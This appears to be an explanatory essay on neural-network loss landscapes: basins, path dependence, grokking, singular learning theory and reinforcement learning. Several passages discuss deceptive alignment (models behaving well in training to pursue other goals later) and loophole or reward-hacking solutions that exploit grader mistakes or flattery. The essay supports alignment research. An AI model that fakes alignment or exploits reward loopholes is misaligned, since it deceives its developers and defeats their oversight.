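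Whether a barrier separates two basins depends on what "basin" means. All these barriers are on straight lines, and both teams also found low-loss curves that go around them. The networks are in different basins if a basin requires low loss along the straight line between them, but they may still belong to one connected low-loss region. Gradient descent does not move in straight lines, so a barrier on the line does not show that training is stuck.

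A defender of the argument can reply that a curve matters only if training could follow it. In the valley that Di Carlo and colleagues analyse, noise pushes a network towards the gentlest walls. If g(y) is the steepness of the walls at position y along the floor, the share of time that the network spends near each position in the long run is

P(y) ∝ 1/√g(y)

(Di Carlo and colleagues have 1/g(y), because they drop the ½ in the loss, ½g(y)x², when they calculate the push along the valley.) The noise strength cancels out of this formula but still affects how quickly the network settles into the pattern. With a single steep direction, the effect is mild. If the walls are four times as steep halfway along, the network is half as likely to be there. But a real network has many steep directions, and their effects multiply. If the curvature doubles in 20 directions, the network is about 1,000 times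 less likely to be in the middle. On one path between image classifiers, all the leading curvatures the team measured rose together in the interior.

Because of this effect, the solutions can still count as separate basins, but only for a given amount of noise and a limited training time. The effect also requires curvature to rise between the two kinds of solution, and nobody has tested whether it does in networks that rely on different cues.

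The claim that training stays in its basin is weaker still. With a large learning rate, Lubana and colleagues' networks crossed a barrier and came to rely less on the planted box. Some of Juneja and colleagues' text classifiers drifted from one cluster towards the other during ordinary fine-tuning.

A basin is also defined by a particular loss function, and developers change the loss function several times while building a language model. A ridge in the pretraining loss need not exist in the loss for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In Soligo and colleagues' experiments, models that gave bad advice only about medicine began giving it on other subjects once the researchers removed a penalty from the loss function.

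### Path dependence

Early training can determine the outcome even without separate basins. The solutions of the toy loss (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² form a single straight line, so they are all connected. Gradient descent on this loss always changes both weights by the same amount, so the starting point determines which solution it reaches. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (½, ½), but one that starts at (1, −1) ends at (1½, −½).

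Researchers in AI safety call this kind of sensitivity path dependence. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger uses it to consider whether training will produce deceptively aligned models, which behave well in training because doing so helps them reach some other goal later. A model that really shares the designer's aims behaves the same way in training, so the training loss cannot distinguish the two. Which one training produces depends on its inductive biases, or its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

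Hubinger describes two scenarios. If path dependence is high, separate runs can end with very different models, and predicting the result requires knowing the order in which a network learns things. If it is low, similar runs all end with essentially the same simple solution. In that case, training can "essentially access the whole manifold of minimal loss solutions" and ends at the simplest one.

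The evidence is mixed. For high path dependence, Hubinger points to copies of BERT that were fine-tuned on the same data but generalized very differently, and to reinforcement learning, where identical set-ups sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. For low path dependence, he cites Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent reaches a given solution about as often as drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit the data. He also cites grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and much later learns the general rule. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence but takes both possibilities seriously.

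*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, by Vivek Hebbar and Hubinger, splits path dependence into separate questions, such as how much runs differ, whether they fall into distinct clusters, and whether structures learned early survive to the end. If path dependence is high, a check halfway through training is a good guide to the final model and early interventions can have lasting effects, but laboratories may have to copy one another's procedures exactly to get the same result. If it is low, a late reorganization of the network can invalidate the results of an early check.

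Hebbar and Hubinger suggest that low path dependence could come from having many low-loss paths between solutions. The toy loss shows that something, such as noise or a slope, must also move the network along those paths.

Consistent results across random seeds don't rule out sensitivity to deliberate changes. An outcome with odds of one in 10¹⁵ will almost never turn up by chance, but briefly training with an unusual penalty might produce it every time. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post also doubts that one answer holds for all of machine learning. Some training procedures are clearly path dependent, and it is hard to establish that any are not, because this requires showing that two models behave alike on practically all inputs.

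For language models, the discussion is mostly speculative. *Speculation on path dependance in large language models* guesses that path dependence is low to moderate in pretraining and higher in reinforcement learning, but its author stresses that this rests on intuition. Another hypothesis is that more thorough pretraining makes fine-tuning less path dependent, because one set of features then stands out as the most useful. This fits the difference that Juneja and colleagues found between BERT and RoBERTa, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

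### The case for one connected region

The opposing argument is shorter:

1. The solution set of a large network is connected.
2. Intended and loophole solutions both belong to it.
3. Therefore, training can drift from one kind to the other at no cost in loss.

No theorem establishes the first premise for networks of practical size. The theorems that connect every solution require at least one first-layer neuron per training example. The experimental evidence consists of paths between networks found by ordinary training. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (Tian and colleagues, 2025) hypothesizes that all such networks lie in one connected region. Like the single-basin conjecture, this hypothesis might not cover solutions that training almost never finds.

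The solution set can contain both intended and loophole solutions, depending on the loss threshold and the quality of the training signal. If graders mark some good answers wrong, or prefer flattering answers to honest ones, the intended solution has a higher loss than a solution that exploits these mistakes. A strict enough threshold then excludes the intended solutions but not the loophole ones.

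The weakest part of the argument is the step from the premises to the conclusion, because a path can exist without training ever following it. If the loss is exactly equal along a path, the gradient along it is zero, and only noise can move the network in either direction. Suppose a network takes random steps of equal length in a region with a million flat directions. Each step moves it very little in any one direction, so covering 100 step lengths in a chosen direction takes about 10 billion steps. If a slight slope instead moves the network one hundredth of a step length in that direction at every step, the same distance takes 10,000 steps.

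Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023), in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, give two examples in which connectedness and ease of optimization come apart. They maximize a reward instead of minimizing a loss. The first function is shaped like a volcano:

g(x, y) = 4(x² + y²) − (x² + y²)²

In the first function, the points above any given height form a connected region, either a disc or a ring, but an optimizer that starts exactly at the centre of the crater has no slope to follow. The second function has two separate peaks of equal height and no other flat point, so climbing always works even though the best points are disconnected.

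### Walking along the ridge

Some researchers hope to use connectedness to move from an ordinary trained network to one that performs equally well but is easier to understand. This could work if the Rashomon set, the set of models that fit the data about equally well, forms a connected ridge. One proposal is to look for a point on the ridge where some neuron has no effect, delete that neuron, and repeat until no more can be removed. One would use the curvature of the loss to find directions that stay on the ridge.

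A small trial with an image classifier of about 270,000 weights reproduced a low-loss curve between two trained networks. The curvature of the loss was lower along this curve than in other directions but not zero, possibly because of noise. The trial did not get as far as finding a more understandable network.

The plan also has a problem that better measurements would not solve. Networks along a low-loss path can rely on different cues, so the understandable network at the end may behave differently from the original on new inputs. It could replace the original, but studying it would not reveal how the original works. The path would therefore need to keep behaviour constant on much more than the training data.

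### When the ground slopes

Solutions below a threshold rarely have exactly the same loss, and small differences can decide where training ends. In the model of cows and grass, every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits the ordinary pictures. If one training picture in a thousand shows a cow on a beach, with no grass, and is labelled correctly, it adds (w₁ − 1)²/1000 to the loss. This leaves (1, 0), which uses shape, as the only exact solution. If the labeller missed the cow, the picture adds w₁²/1000 instead, and the only exact solution is (0, 1), which uses grass.

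One picture in a thousand thus determines which end of the floor training approaches, although getting there may take a long time. A connected floor helps training reach the intended solution when the remaining slope leads towards it. When the loophole scores better, training would move steadily towards the loophole instead of drifting there by chance, so the danger is greater than the argument for one region implies.

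### How a network groks

Grokking is a clear case of a network moving from one kind of solution to another while the data stay the same. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2, but with 113 hours instead of 12. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

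By examining the weights, they worked out the general method that the network had learned. It places each number on a circle and adds numbers by rotation. To test a candidate answer c for the sum of a and b, it computes a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five values of k. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. For a wrong answer, some of them are lower, so the right answer gets the highest score.

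Knowing this let them measure the progress of the general circuit, the part of the network that carries out this method, before it showed in the network's answers. They removed the five frequencies from the outputs to test the network without the circuit, and removed everything else to test the circuit alone.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Training loss without the circuit | Loss with the circuit alone |
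|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

In the middle phase, the ordinary training loss stays flat while the network relies increasingly on the general circuit. The sudden improvement on new pairs comes later, when the network loses what it memorized. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same three phases in networks that learned other mathematical operations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that grokking also occurs outside such tasks.

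Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why a network moves from memorizing its training data to a general solution. The network learns a memorizing circuit quickly, but that circuit needs larger weights than a general one to give equally confident answers. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, therefore favours the general circuit once both fit the data.

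Their toy model has two strengths, w_G for the general circuit and w_M for the memorizing one. Both circuits give the same answers on the training data, so the training loss depends only on w_G + w_M. The solutions therefore form a flat line from one circuit to the other, as in the model of cows and grass. Adding weight decay gives the loss a slope along this line.

The tilt can include a ridge. In a network of κ layers, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^κ, so the weights need to grow only as the κth root of a circuit's strength. If w_G = t and w_M = 1 − t, the penalty is proportional to

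P_G² · t^(2/κ) + P_M² · (1 − t)^(2/κ)

where P_G and P_M are the sizes of the weights that each circuit needs at full strength. Take P_G = 1 and P_M = 2. With one layer, the penalty is lowest at t = 0.8, so training ends with a mixture of both circuits. With four layers, it starts at 4 at the memorizing end, rises to about 4.12 at t = 0.06, and then falls to 1 at the general end. The full objective now has a low ridge that does not appear in the training loss. A network that has already built some of the general circuit can start on the far side of it.

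Varma and colleagues also predicted that networks could go back from generalizing to memorizing. Memorizing requires smaller weights as the training set shrinks, whereas the general circuit needs weights of the same size for any number of examples. Below a critical dataset size, weight decay should therefore favour memorizing. When they took a network that had already grokked and trained it further on a much smaller dataset, its test accuracy collapsed. They call this ungrokking. Because it only requires removing examples, the general solution still answers every remaining training example correctly, yet training moves the network away from it. This is strong evidence against the claim that training stays with the kind of solution it has reached. Near the critical size, one network settled at 83% test accuracy, which suggests a lasting mixture of the two circuits.

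The loss can still slope downward after training accuracy reaches 100%. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network without weight decay. It classified all its training pairs correctly by about epoch 1,000, but the training loss kept falling from about 0.002 to 0.0002 as the network learned to generalize. They then changed only the choice of training pairs, so that a + b and b + a were either both in the training set or both outside it. None of ten runs grokked. When they made this true of only 60% of the pairs, grokking returned. Continued descent is therefore not enough for grokking, because the training data must also contain enough information to lead the descent to the general rule.

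Tian and colleagues conjecture that the solutions for the full addition table form one connected region, because they found low-loss paths between all ten pairs of networks they tried. But a network that has memorized only half the table has a high loss on the rest, so it is outside this region, and the conjecture doesn't cover the move from memorizing to generalizing. The training run is better evidence of a low-loss route for that move, although its loss sometimes spikes.

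### Do basins correspond to algorithms?

A third position, also inspired by grokking, is that algorithms should not be assigned to basins at all. A forum post on Nanda and colleagues' results argues that the network builds the general circuit while memorization still determines its answers. On this view, one point in parameter space contains parts of two algorithms, and what looks like a single descent into one basin improves both. The post therefore rejects the common picture of a network that wanders around the floor of a memorization basin until it happens to find a way into another basin that contains the general algorithm.

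The post warns AI alignment researchers that a network might develop a badly behaved algorithm if that algorithm can reach a lower loss, even if a developer has tried to shape training so that a well-behaved one has a very large basin. The network might build the badly behaved algorithm in small pieces that researchers could mistake for noise.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network did not use the five frequencies during the first 1,400 epochs, which does not support the post's claim that the general circuit begins to form at the very start of training. The experiment also used small networks with far more weights than examples, and they did not grok without weight decay or some other regularization. Large language models may not behave the same way.

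Others reply that the post defines a basin too loosely. Under a stricter definition, all the points in a basin implement the same algorithm, including its intermediate steps, and differ only by symmetries of the network. Each new piece of circuitry then moves the network to another basin, and grokking passes through dozens of them.

Under this strict definition, the link between basins and algorithms holds, but only by definition. Neighbouring basins in this sense need no barrier between them, so a network may move from one to another during training. The argument for separate basins also needs the assumption that training stays in the basin it enters, which the strict definition doesn't justify. The dispute is therefore largely about words. Neither side denies the important finding that a network can build a second solution while the first still determines its behaviour.

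### A connected region can still be lopsided

Whether a region is connected does not determine how much of it each kind of solution occupies. Two balls joined by a thin tube form one connected region. If one ball has half the radius of the other, it has an eighth of the volume in three dimensions, but about 10⁻³⁰¹ of the volume in a thousand dimensions. If gradient descent finds each kind of solution roughly as often as random sampling would, as Mingard and colleagues' work suggests, these volume ratios may affect which kind it finds more than connectedness does.

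Permutation symmetry might seem to change these ratios, because reordering a layer of m neurons gives up to m! copies of every solution. But if A is a patch of intended solutions and B a patch of loophole solutions, and all the neurons in each are distinct and active, then both have m! copies of equal size:

(m! · volume of A) / (m! · volume of B) = (volume of A) / (volume of B)

The copies cancel, however wide the layer is.

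A low-loss region has more volume when some neurons are idle. Consider a ReLU neuron with d input weights and one output weight. When the neuron is active, the solution constrains d of the d + 1 directions in which these weights can move. The remaining direction is free because enlarging the input weights and shrinking the output weight by the same factor leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged. If the loss rises quadratically and must stay below ε, the weights can move about √ε in each constrained direction, so an active neuron contributes a factor of about (√ε)^d to the volume. When the neuron is idle, only its output weight must stay near zero, so the factor is about √ε. With d = 10 and ε = 0.0001, and ignoring constants, making one neuron idle multiplies the volume by 10¹⁸.

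Idle neurons also reduce the number of separate copies, because swapping two of them gives a point in the same patch. With three idle neurons, there are one-sixth as many copies, but each is about 10⁵⁴ times larger. Duplicate neurons have a similar effect, since two identical neurons can share their output weight in any proportion. A solution that needs fewer distinct neurons therefore takes up much more volume.

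Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models whose weights are partly redundant, makes this precise. It shows that the volume of weight space with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. In the simplest cases λ is half the number of fixed directions, so a solution with a lower λ is simpler and takes up more room. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) derives λ for networks with one hidden layer and squared activations, and describes grokking as a move from a region with high λ to one with low λ.

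The simpler solution is not always the intended one. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, compare a simple loophole solution U with a complex intended solution V. In Bayesian statistics, which weighs all parameter settings by how well they fit n examples, the log-odds of U over V are approximately

n · (loss of V − loss of U) + (λ of V − λ of U) · log n

Suppose the loophole has a loss 0.01 higher than the intended solution but a λ that is 20 lower. With 1,000 examples, the first term is −10 and the second is about 138, so the loophole is strongly preferred. The intended solution becomes preferred only at around 20,000 examples. A loophole can thus be the preferred solution even when the loss decreases away from it.

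Gradient descent does not sample in this way, and the number of examples is not the same as training time. Cullen and colleagues therefore treat which region the statistics favour and when training moves there as separate questions. The formula can help answer only the first question.

### When the model makes its own data

So far, the training data have been fixed. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from the results of its own actions, so the data change as the model changes.

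In reinforcement learning, a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Zeng and colleagues proved that the policies earning at least a given average reward form a connected set when the problem has finitely many states and actions and every policy keeps revisiting all the states. They extended this result to policies computed by certain over-parameterized networks.

Their path between two policies blends how often each policy takes each action in each state. The average reward is a sum over these frequencies, so on the way from policy 1 to policy 2 it changes at a constant rate:

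J(α) = (1 − α) · J₁ + α · J₂

The same path works for every reward function. If policy 1 does the task as intended, policy 2 exploits a loophole, and both earn the same reward in training, then the training reward stays constant along the path from policy 1 to policy 2, while the reward the designer cares about falls steadily. Language models do not come close to meeting the theorem's assumptions, and the theorem does not imply that training would follow this path.

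The average reward in a fixed environment is a fixed landscape, but training estimates its slope from the model's recent outputs, so the estimate reflects chance features of those outputs. *Speculation on path dependance in large language models* gives the example of a model that writes ten answers, of which two are correct, and both happen to use British spelling. Training then reinforces British spelling along with correctness. The next batch contains more British spelling, so later correct answers are more likely to have it too. Spelling has no effect on the average reward, so the coincidence has started to move the model along a direction in which the landscape is flat.

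A loophole can spread in the same way, except that it does earn more reward. A model that never tries the loophole gets no signal about it. Once an attempt succeeds by chance, training makes further attempts more likely, and a slope towards the loophole appears in the data. Measurements on outputs collected before that point could show a flat landscape. Testing whether the landscape is flat between two models trained by reinforcement learning would require generating new outputs from each intermediate model and scoring them.
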